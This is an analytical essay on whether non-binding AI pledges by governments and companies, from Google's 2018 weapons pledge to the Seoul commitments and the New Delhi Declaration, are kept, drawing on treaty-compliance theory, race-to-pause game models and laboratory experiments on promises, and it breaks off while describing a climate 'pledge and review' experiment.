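# How non-binding AI commitments by governments and companies have held up over time

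## What these promises are and what counts as keeping one

Since 2018 governments and technology companies have made many public promises about artificial intelligence that no court or agency could enforce. Ministers sign some at summits, and companies post others on their websites. Google made an early one after thousands of its employees signed a petition in the spring of 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI, and dozens resigned. In June the company responded with a list of work it would refuse, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In its *AI Principles*, it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use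 AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In April 2026 it signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its models on classified tasks for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The following month the Pentagon named Google among eight companies whose AI it would run on its classified networks.

It is hard to say whether Google broke its promise. The company had removed the pledge fourteen months before the contract, and the old text ended with a warning that the list "may evolve". While the pledge was in place, outsiders had little means of checking what Google built for its customers.

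### Promises without legal force

A commitment is a public statement by a state or company that it will or will not do something. "Pledge" and "promise" mean the same thing here. A commitment is non-binding if, when it was made, it created no legal duty that a court or regulator could enforce. Lawyers call non-binding declarations, codes and principles that guide conduct "soft law".

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, issues both binding and non-binding instruments. Its Decisions bind every member that did not abstain. Its Recommendations, such as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), are not binding, but they count as political commitments, and the OECD expects governments that adhere to them to "do their best" to carry them out.

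A text can be firmly worded and still be non-binding. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics explicitly bans the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, according to UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). But the Recommendation is non-binding, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*, so a government that runs a social scoring system faces no penalty under it. Even a signed contract can contain non-binding passages. Google's deal with the Pentagon includes a line that the AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that such phrasing marks a use as unwelcome without making it a breach.

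Non-binding promises differ a good deal in how precisely they specify who must do what, by when, and what evidence would show it was done. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues found that the eight commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were vague about what evidence would show they had been kept. To score the companies, the researchers had to break the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. For example, the companies committed to "protecting children", which could mean stopping a model from generating abuse images or watching how young children use a chatbot. A company might do either and neglect the other.

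What a commitment covers matters as much as how strongly it is worded. The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to a company's next model if that model was less powerful than GPT-4. When a second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

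People also judge a pledge's precision by comparison. Kelleher's 2018 headline called Google's pledge vague, with some reason, because the text ruled out technologies whose "principal purpose" was injury, which leaves room to argue over software that sorts drone footage. Seven years later, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) described the same pledge as clear and bold, because it was now being compared with the wording that replaced it. Google announced the rewrite in a post, *Responsible AI*, which cited global competition for AI leadership and promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" while weighing benefits against risks. It is hard to name a contract that would plainly contradict this wording, whereas a weapons contract could in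 principle have contradicted the 2018 text.

Promises are easiest to check when they include a deliverable, something outsiders can confirm exists, such as a report, a new body or a sum of money. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's policy on testing its most capable models and on what it will do if they prove dangerous. The companies also promised to "continually invest" in their ability to manage risk, but no single document could show whether they have.

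### The main commitments since 2018

| Date | Commitment | Who made it | Signatories | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google's AI principles | One company | 1 | Seven aims for AI and four kinds of application Google would not pursue |
| May 2019 | OECD AI principles | States | 42, later 47 | Five principles for trustworthy AI and five policy recommendations |
| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | States | 193 | Shared values, with policy guidance on data, education, work and health |
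| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Companies | 7; 15 from September 2023; 16 from July 2024 | Eight promises on testing, security, labelling of AI content and public reporting |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 governments, for companies to follow | No company signing of the White House kind | Eleven commitments on risk management, data protection, standards and transparency |
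| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | States | 28 countries and the EU | Recognition of serious risks from the most capable models, and a promise to cooperate on them |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies | 16; 20 from February 2025 | A published safety framework, and no release of a model whose risks stay above the company's own limits |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | States | About 60, without the US and UK | Shared priorities for inclusive and sustainable AI |
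| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | States | 92 | Support for voluntary initiatives on access, skills, science, security and energy use |
| From 2023 | Company safety frameworks | Individual companies | One per document | Danger thresholds, tests for them, and the steps a company will take on reaching one |

Most of the signatory lists have grown. The OECD principles began with the organisation's 36 members at the time and six other countries (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019), and the OECD now lists 47 adherents. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more followed (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined a year after the first group (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration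 Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul list days before the Paris summit. A fair comparison has to allow for the shorter time that later signatories have had to act.

Two of the summits produced separate promises by states and by companies, which press coverage tends to treat as one. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which Australia's Department of Industry reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The company commitments are in a separate document with different signatories. At Bletchley Park, states issued a declaration, and eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

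The New Delhi Declaration is a borderline case under this definition. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and IFAD (a UN fund for rural development), and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) noted that both the US and China had endorsed it. But its signatories mostly "take note of" platforms and guidelines that the text labels voluntary, which leaves little for a state to break. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

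### Compliance, effect and depth

A government or company complies with a commitment when it does what the commitment says, whatever its reasons. The commitment's effect is the difference between what the government or company did and what it would have done without the commitment. It is easy to measure compliance and then mistakenly claim to have shown an effect.

Suppose a company promises to give outside testers a certain number of days with each new model before release. Let *c* be the number of days it promised, *a* the number it gave, and *b* the number it would have given without the promise. The company complied if *a* is at least *c*. The effect of the promise is *a* − *b*. The depth of the promise is *c* − *b*, the number of days it required beyond what the company would have given anyway.

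Suppose one company promises testers 10 days and gives them 10, but would have done so anyway. It has complied fully, but its promise had no depth and no effect. Another company promises 30 days and gives 20, but would otherwise have given none. It has failed to comply, but its promise gained testers 20 days. Scoring only on compliance would rank the first company above the second.

Many parts of real commitments are shallow. Wang and colleagues point out that a company with no audio or image models meets the promise to label AI-made audio and images without doing anything, and that the market already rewards companies for reporting what their models can do. Repeating an earlier promise also adds little. In the Seoul text, the companies affirm a list of current best practices that matches, item for item, the eight commitments in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence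 Companies* (2023), its copy of the July 2023 White House announcement. Nine of the 16 original Seoul signatories had already made those promises in Washington. For those nine, the depth of the Seoul text came from the framework due by a fixed date and the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below their own thresholds.

### Six outcomes

Each commitment has one of six outcomes. The test in the right-hand column separates each outcome from the one below it.

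| Outcome | What happened | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The promisor did everything the words required, on time | Did it leave any part undone or late? Then at most partly kept |
| Partly kept | The promisor met some parts and missed others | Does it claim full success on a narrower reading than the words first had? Then reinterpreted |
| Reinterpreted | The text stands, but the promisor counts something less, or something else, as satisfying it | Did it alter or delete the words themselves? Then revised |
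| Revised | The promisor changed or deleted the text, openly or without announcement | Does the old text still stand, with nobody acting on it or accounting for it? Then lapsed |
| Lapsed | The date passed or the promise fell out of use, and the promisor gave no account | Did it act against the words while they stood? Then broken |
| Broken | The promisor did what the standing words ruled out, or took a step without meeting the condition it had set for that step | |

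Under this scheme, Google's weapons pledge counts as revised. That label doesn't establish whether Google kept the pledge between 2018 and 2025, which needs separate evidence. A revision is also not always a retreat, since the OECD revised its principles in 2023 and 2024 to include generative AI in their definition of an AI system and to add passages on misinformation and on the ability to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

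Some commitments allow for their own revision. The Seoul signatories wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they would publish their reasons when this happened. A company that loosens its safety framework still keeps this part of its Seoul commitment if it publicly explains why, but breaks it if it makes the change silently. This distinction matters in practice because several companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

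### What any study of these promises has to establish

Nobody observes what a promisor would have done without its promise, the quantity *b* above. Researchers can compare a company's conduct before and after it signed, but AI technology and the AI market change so quickly that much of that conduct would have changed anyway. They can also compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, but companies choose what to sign, and a promise is easiest to make for a company that already does what it describes. This comparison can therefore overstate a pledge's effect. It can also understate the effect if a pledge by the leading firms sets a norm that others copy, because the non-signatories then improve too. Experiments that assign promises by lot avoid the problem of choice, but they study people in a laboratory rather than companies with billions at stake. Wang and colleagues suggest,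 more modestly, that companies report six months after a pledge on what they have done about each commitment. These reports would help to show what companies had changed because of the pledge, although they would rely on the companies' own word about their intentions.

A study must also explain how outsiders can tell whether a promise was kept. The Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) that some of the pledges in the White House's first agreements called for outside oversight without saying who would do the auditing. Wang and colleagues therefore worked from what companies had published about themselves. A zero in their scoring means that they did not find sufficient public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Apart from their pledge on public reporting,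 the companies had never promised to publish proof.

Self-reporting fills part of the gap. According to the OECD, a reporting framework for the G7 code launched in February 2025, and Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) followed in April. Such a report is better evidence of what a company is willing to say on the record than of what its engineers do. Government promises present the same difficulty, since the OECD committee that proposed the AI principles also reports on how well countries carry them out.

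Even with better reporting, secrecy limits how far outsiders can check whether promises are kept. The Seoul signatories exempted themselves from public disclosure where it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of how a company protects its models would help someone steal them. Promises not to do something are the hardest to verify, because a single violation breaks them and the absence of known violations doesn't prove they were kept. More than 600 Google employees made a related point in 2026 when they asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. They argued that even Google's own representatives cannot know how the customer uses the technology on such contracts.

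## Why a promise nobody can enforce is kept or broken

Treaties are legally binding, but usually no court can compel a state to obey them, a weakness they share with voluntary AI pledges. Political scientists and lawyers have long argued about why states keep treaties anyway, and their answers also apply, with some changes, to AI commitments. More recently, game theorists have modelled AI companies that must decide whether to slow down while a rival keeps going.

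### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) analyzes "hard" and "soft" law in terms of three properties. Obligation means that a rule legally binds those who accepted it. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what they must do. Delegation means that they have given third parties, such as courts, authority to interpret and apply it. Each is a matter of degree, and drafters can strengthen one while keeping the others weak.

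| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Seoul company commitments on AI (2024) | Low | Mixed | Low |
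| New Delhi Declaration on AI (2026) | Low | Low | Low |

Abbott and colleagues assigned the ratings for the four older texts. The Seoul text counts as mixed because its promise to publish a safety framework is precise but its promise on investment is not.

States often choose looser commitments on purpose, especially where they disagree about norms and want to protect their autonomy. Such commitments are also quicker to agree on and easier to adjust as the parties learn more. Guzman (2003) lists formal treaty status, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as ways for a state to make its promise more credible, all of which make a violation more damaging to the state that commits it. A state that suspects it may one day want to violate the agreement has reason to limit that damage.

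Vague wording does more damage when no outsider has authority to interpret it. Domestic law can use a vague standard such as "do not drive recklessly" because a court decides afterwards what counted as reckless. Abbott and colleagues point out that states mostly interpret vague international rules for themselves, and no legislature overturns a self-serving reading. AI companies are in the same position with their own pledges.

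But a precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below their usual speed. A sign reading "drive slowly" would slow them to 40, while a speed limit of 55 wouldn't slow them at all.

A company can raise delegation without waiting for a law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says these evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. The arrangement is voluntary, so obligation stays low. But evaluators who already have this access are harder to mislead about what a promise meant, and people would notice if the company ended it.

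### Why high compliance can mean shallow promises

Suppose ten companies would each run 10 outside tests of their models a year without promising anything. Nine of them promise 11 tests and run 11. The tenth promises 30 and runs 20. Nine of the ten companies keep their promises, but the broken promise leads to 10 extra tests, more than the 9 from all the kept promises combined. If the tenth company is embarrassed into promising and running only 11 tests the next year, compliance rises to 100 per cent, but the total number of extra tests falls from 19 to 10.

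Downs, Rocke and colleagues (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that counting treaty violations can mislead, because states choose what they agree to and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. They compared a scholar who counts violations to a school board member who judges orchestras by their wrong notes. Her district has cut rehearsals, but its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in the next district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

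Their model shows why deeper promises need stronger enforcement. Two states with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each can gain by cheating until the other retaliates. As the promised cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their worked example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

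The same reasoning applies to a company and its tests. Let *c* be the number it promised and *b* the number it would have run anyway, as before. Each extra test costs *k*. Outsiders notice a broken promise with probability *q*, and exposure then costs the company *L* in lost reputation, staff or contracts. A company that weighs only these things keeps its promise if

*k*(*c* − *b*) ≤ *qL*.

If a test costs $1 million, *q* is one half and *L* is $10 million, the right-hand side is $5 million. The company will run one extra test to keep a promise of 11 tests, but it won't spend $20 million on twenty extra tests to keep a promise of 30. It may still run some of the twenty, since outsiders are more likely to notice a large shortfall than a small one.

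Downs and colleagues found that the historical record mostly fitted their argument. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers, and the second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Trade commitments did become much deeper, and enforcement grew with them. Under the old rules a state could veto a ruling against it, but the World Trade Organization adopts rulings unless every member objects.

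The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War fit this argument less well, because they made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answered that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so earlier Soviet arms production is a poor guide to what the Soviets would have built without the treaties. That is a fair point, but their argument depends heavily on a baseline that nobody can observe.

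Promises that require little change are not necessarily cynical. Raustiala (2010) observed in *Information and International Agreements* that states are often unsure what a commitment will cost to carry out, so they write something close to the status quo into the treaty. An AI company that promises safeguards for models it has not yet built faces at least as much uncertainty.

### The case that most failures are not cheating

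Downs and colleagues were responding to what they called the "managerial" school, whose best-known members were the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states seldom set out to violate a treaty. They attributed most apparent violations to ambiguous wording, a state's limited capacity to do what it promised, or the time that large social and economic changes take. If so, punishment is mostly irrelevant, and it is better to clarify the terms, help states that are struggling to comply, and make everyone's conduct more visible.

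"On Compliance" (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, treats states' tendency to comply with treaties as a working assumption rather than a proven fact, because nobody could count all the occasions on which a state might have broken its word. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is not obvious how to score that record. The paper gives three reasons for the assumption. Governments have limited time to reconsider old decisions, so they follow existing rules by default. Officials who want to break a rule openly have to persuade colleagues whose routines assume that it stands. And states negotiate treaties to suit their interests in the first place.

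Some of this applies well to AI. The phrase "protecting children" in the 2023 White House commitments is ambiguous in the way Chayes and Chayes described. Lack of capacity is a weaker excuse for a large company that failed to publish a document than for one that failed to keep a model's risks below a promised threshold, since keeping that promise may depend on research that nobody has finished.

Two of Chayes and Chayes's reasons are weaker for company pledges. They emphasized the norm that states must obey treaties, but a non-binding pledge does not create that legal duty. They also noted that amending a treaty is slow and that a dissatisfied party can block it, whereas a company can quickly rewrite its pledge on its own. A company that no longer wants to keep a promise usually faces milder criticism if it revises the text before acting against it, because critics can then accuse it of changing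 its policy but not of lying.

If Chayes and Chayes are right, failures should cluster among vague promises and among promisors short of money or expertise, whereas if Downs and colleagues are right, many failures should involve clear promises that the promisor had the means to keep but had come to regret. Downs and colleagues give an example that neither ambiguity nor poverty explains. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones came out closer to 36,000.

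### When a pledge to pause can hold

A promise to stop or slow development requires more of a company than most promises do, because a company that keeps it may lose its place to a rival. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 10. If both pause or both race, they get 5 each. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. If either races, both also face a risk of disaster, with an expected loss of *D* each.

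| What they do | Payoffs to A and B | If *D* = 2 | If *D* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| A races, B pauses | 9 − *D*, 1 − *D* | 7, −1 | 3, −5 |
| A pauses, B races | 1 − *D*, 9 − *D* | −1, 7 | −5, 3 |
| Both race | 5 − *D*, 5 − *D* | 3, 3 | −1, −1 |

When *D* is 2, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A earns more by racing. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B pauses, and 3 instead of −1 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 3, although both would prefer the 5 they would get if both paused. Suppose A has promised to pause no matter what. B races, and A gets 4 less than it would by racing in every round until it drops the promise. A therefore has a reason to drop it even if its managers were sincere when they made it.

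When *D* is 6, the companies are in an assurance game. A does best to pause if B pauses (5 against 3) and to race if B races (−1 against −5). A promise to pause as long as the other company does the same can therefore hold without a penalty, if each company is confident enough that the other will pause. A does better to pause if it thinks the probability that B will pause is at least 4/*D*, which is two thirds when *D* is 6 and two fifths when *D* is 10. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once *D* exceeds 4, the extra market share that a company gains by racing alone.

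A conditional promise can survive even in the prisoner's dilemma if the companies face the same choice repeatedly and each can see what the other is doing. Suppose they choose every quarter, value each quarter's payoff at nine tenths of the previous one's, and race in every later quarter once they discover that the other has raced. With *D* at 2, a company that cheats gains 2 a quarter while its racing stays secret and loses 2 a quarter afterwards. Cheating benefits the company only if the secret lasts at least seven quarters.

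Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached similar results in a more realistic model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, between zero and the firms' top speed of one. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm has outrun safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant level of risk that would make racing worth the same to a firm as the changing risk it actually faces:

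- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and "pacing" are stable. Pacing here means that the leader lets safety and its rival catch up, after which both advance no faster than safety does.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between those cutoffs, both firms would prefer pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh write that "one firm cannot obtain that outcome simply by slowing down". In one of their simulations, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader facing a rival committed to racing earned only about 1.5 per cent less by slowing down than by racing, but that was enough to make racing its best choice.

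They then assumed that firms see only the models their rivals have released, and only after a delay. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a firm build a large lead before its rival finds out. But in an earlier model where stopping is permanent, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that faster detection sometimes destroys an agreement to stop early, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

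Company leaders talk about slowing down in conditional terms. Fudenberg and Koh quote an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asking Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In his September essay, Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to outside evaluators, but wrote that common limits on the pace of progress need coordination between companies, and probably help from governments. A company loses little of its lead by giving evaluators access, but could lose a great deal of it by slowing down alone. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above a company's own thresholds makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on.

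States face a version of the same problem. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Depending on how bad the states think a loss of control would be, the result is a race, a game of trust like the one above, or a pause that each state would choose even if the other raced. In another case, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake.

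These models assume that both sides agree about the danger, but in practice they may not. If A thinks *D* is 6 and B thinks it is 2, B will race, and A's best response is to race as well. If both think the danger is small enough, there is no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always cut corners do better than two who never do, unless the accumulated risk of losing their winnings exceeds about 13 per cent. New evidence about risk can therefore change which promises will hold, even if their wording stays the same.

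### Reasons to keep a promise, and reasons to blur it

The payoffs above leave out the harm that breaking a promise does to the party that breaks it. Chayes and Chayes gave the example of the treaty that restricted American and Soviet missile defences. Without the treaty, a new Soviet defence system would have drawn a military or political response in kind, whereas building it in violation of the treaty would have damaged relations on every subject for years. Similarly, a broken safety pledge might make regulators and customers doubt a company's other assurances.

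How much a company loses depends on who is watching and what they want. Voters and journalists may punish a broken promise, but investors may punish a kept one if it delays a product. Employees can be more demanding, because they know what the company is doing and are costly to replace. Google's employees pushed it into its 2018 weapons pledge. In September 2026, two Anthropic employees resigned with public warnings about safety shortly before Amodei called for a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. The timing doesn't show that the resignations caused his call.

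Companies that expect regulation have another reason to keep a promise, though it weakens if a law becomes less likely. If a law will soon require the same thing, keeping the promise early adds little burden, and a company that has already complied will want the law to bind its rivals too. Amodei asked governments to require other leading companies to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Business Standard reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, which reduced the disadvantage of going first before any law required it.

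Parties to a promise also have good and bad reasons to be vague. Negotiators who disagree may settle on language that "can mean what each party wants it to mean", as Chayes and Chayes put it. They may not know enough about the future to be specific. The North Atlantic Treaty has lasted for decades with very general wording, while detailed rules, like those of the US tax code, produce loopholes. A government may also want credit for a promise it has little intention of keeping. Chayes and Chayes acknowledged that some states sign human rights treaties to appease a constituency.

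Drafters have standard ways to soften a promise without removing it. Abbott and colleagues describe duties that apply only after a state has considered its own priorities, as in the UN climate convention, and verbs such as "endeavor", as in the International Monetary Fund's rules. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. AI companies keep similar discretion when they reserve the right to let their policies "evolve".

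### What to expect if these theories are right

A match between wording and outcome would not prove that the wording caused the outcome. Simmons, reviewing research on treaty compliance, warned that a treaty's influence is hard to separate from the purposes that led states to write it. The following predictions therefore concern promises of similar depth, as far as anyone can judge depth.

1. Precision: companies and governments will keep precise promises more often than vague ones. When they stop wanting to keep a precise promise, they will revise or break it, whereas they will reinterpret a vague one or let it lapse. If vague promises do just as well when outsiders judge them by a fixed standard, the prediction is wrong.
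2. Dates: promisors will deliver more often when a promise has a deadline, and much of the delivery will come just before it. Undated promises will mostly lapse without anyone being able to say when.
3. Named actors: a promise that assigns a task to a particular company, ministry or official will do better than one that "we" will cooperate, because critics know whom to blame and somebody's routine work includes carrying it out.
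4. Monitoring: promises will do better when outsiders can check them quickly. On Chayes and Chayes's account visibility should help a good deal by itself, while on Downs and colleagues' account it should help with deep promises only if exposure leads to a real loss.
5. Conditionality: companies will weaken or drop unconditional promises to pause when a rival pulls ahead. Conditional promises will last longer, but some will last only because their condition never comes about, so the survival of the text is poor evidence that anyone slowed down.

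## Experiments on promises, vague wording and public review

Experiments avoid the problem that companies choose their own promises, because the experimenter decides who can make a promise, how vague it may be and whether anyone reviews the result. The main experiments used samples of the American public or students playing for small sums, and were about climate change or trust between strangers rather than AI.

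### Promises between strangers

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for one round of a trust game. Player A can stay out, which gives both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 unless it lands on one. Since a roll of one also leaves A with nothing, A can't tell from a zero payoff whether B took the $14. A purely selfish B takes the $14, and an A who expects this stays out.

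In some sessions, B could first write A a non-binding message. Only 44 per cent of Bs chose to roll without messages, compared with 67 per cent with them. The share of pairs in which A trusted B and B rolled rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Messages from B also helped when staying out paid each player $7, which made trusting B less attractive. But when A wrote to B instead, B was no more likely to roll than without messages.

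In the sessions where B could write, 79 per cent of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who made no promise. That gap exaggerates the effect of promising, because people who already meant to roll may have been more willing to say so. Comparing the sessions where B could and could not write gives better evidence, because the total share of Bs who rolled would not have risen if messages had only let trustworthy Bs identify themselves.

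Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the effect to guilt aversion, a dislike of letting down other people's expectations. Let τ be the probability that B thinks A puts on B rolling. Rolling is worth $10 to A on average, so B believes that taking the $14 would leave A $10τ short of what A expected. If γ is B's sensitivity to guilt, B rolls when

14 − 10γτ < 10,

or when γτ is more than 0.4. On this account a promise works by raising τ. The players' guesses fit: in the $5 version with messages from B, the Bs who rolled thought that trusting As expected 73 per cent of Bs to roll, while the Bs who took the money put the figure at 45 per cent. However, the causation could run the other way, since a B who intends to roll may simply assume that A expects it.

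In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the effect of making a promise from the effect of the partner's expectations. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchange messages in pairs before they knew which of them would choose between the $14 and $10 options, now in euros. He then gave half of the choosers a new partner. The choosers knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received from someone else, but the partners did not know whether a switch had happened. A chooser could therefore have a partner who expected good treatment because of someone else's promise.

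Choosers who had promised to roll did so 73 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner. When they faced a new partner who had received a promise from someone else, they rolled 54 per cent of the time, about the same rate as choosers who had made no promise. Yet both groups of promise-makers gave similar estimates of what their partners expected, at 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word, and not only about what others expect of them.

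In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg allowed players to send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and the players behaved much as they did when no messages were possible. This is some evidence against the view that giving one's word is enough, and Charness and Dufwenberg read their results as mainly supporting guilt aversion. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the 2006 game under a double-blind procedure. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, which makes fear of the experimenter's disapproval a less likely explanation.

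The dispute matters for companies because their leaders change. If people feel bound only by promises they made themselves, a new chief executive may feel little obligation to keep a predecessor's pledge. If others' expectations matter more, the successor faces the same pressure as long as employees and the public still expect the company to keep the pledge.

### Vague statements in place of lies

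Laboratory experiments on vagueness have mostly tested statements of fact, which matter for pledges because companies report on their own progress. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) studied 96 participants at Tilburg University, mostly economics and business students, in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, a working paper that a journal published the following year. In each of 21 rounds, a leader and a follower could contribute to a joint project whose value was low, middling or high. Only the leader knew the value, and the follower saw the leader's choice before deciding.

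When the value is middling, the players earn 90 points each if both contribute and 40 each if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets 30 and the other player gets 100. A follower who knows the value is middling therefore earns most by free-riding, but one who thinks the value is as likely to be high as middling does better by contributing. This gives the leader a reason to hide a middling value.

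Some leaders could send only a precise statement of the value. Others could also name several values at once or send a blank message.

| Leader's message | Middling value, precise messages only | Middling value, vague messages allowed | High value, vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise and true | 28% | 28% | 78% |
| Precise and false | 72% | 32% | 3% |
| Vague or blank | Not available | 40% | 19% |

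Leaders sent vague messages instead of lying, while the share who plainly admitted a middling value stayed the same. Because leaders usually announced a high value precisely, a vague message suggested a lower one. Followers mostly missed this. After a leader had contributed, 71 per cent of followers also contributed if the message was "middling or high" and 79 per cent if it was blank, compared with 87 per cent if it was "high".

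More surprisingly, followers also stopped reacting to clear bad news. After a leader contributed and admitted that the value was middling, a third of followers contributed if leaders could send only precise messages, compared with three quarters if vague messages were also available. Serra-Garcia and colleagues suggest that with more possible messages, followers paid less attention to them or found them harder to interpret.

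In this game, hiding the truth often helped both players, since an honest leader risked leaving each of them with 40 points instead of 90. People might be less willing to be vague when it only harms the listener. Each version of the game also had only four independent groups of players, so the statistical tests could easily miss moderate differences. Because the leaders were describing a fact rather than making a promise, the experiment is better evidence about how a company might describe its safety record than about whether it will keep a vaguely worded pledge.

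### What review did to pledges and to contributions

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether peer review makes people promise more, do more, or both. The experiment put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five. Each player had five chips worth 10 cents each and 15 worth €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each player in the group 5 cents. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100.

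After the first 50 chips, each expensive chip cuts the risk by two percentage points, which is worth 40 cents to each player. Including the 5-cent return, a €1 chip earns the group €2.25 but gives the player who contributes it only 45 cents. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player is tempted to let the others pay.

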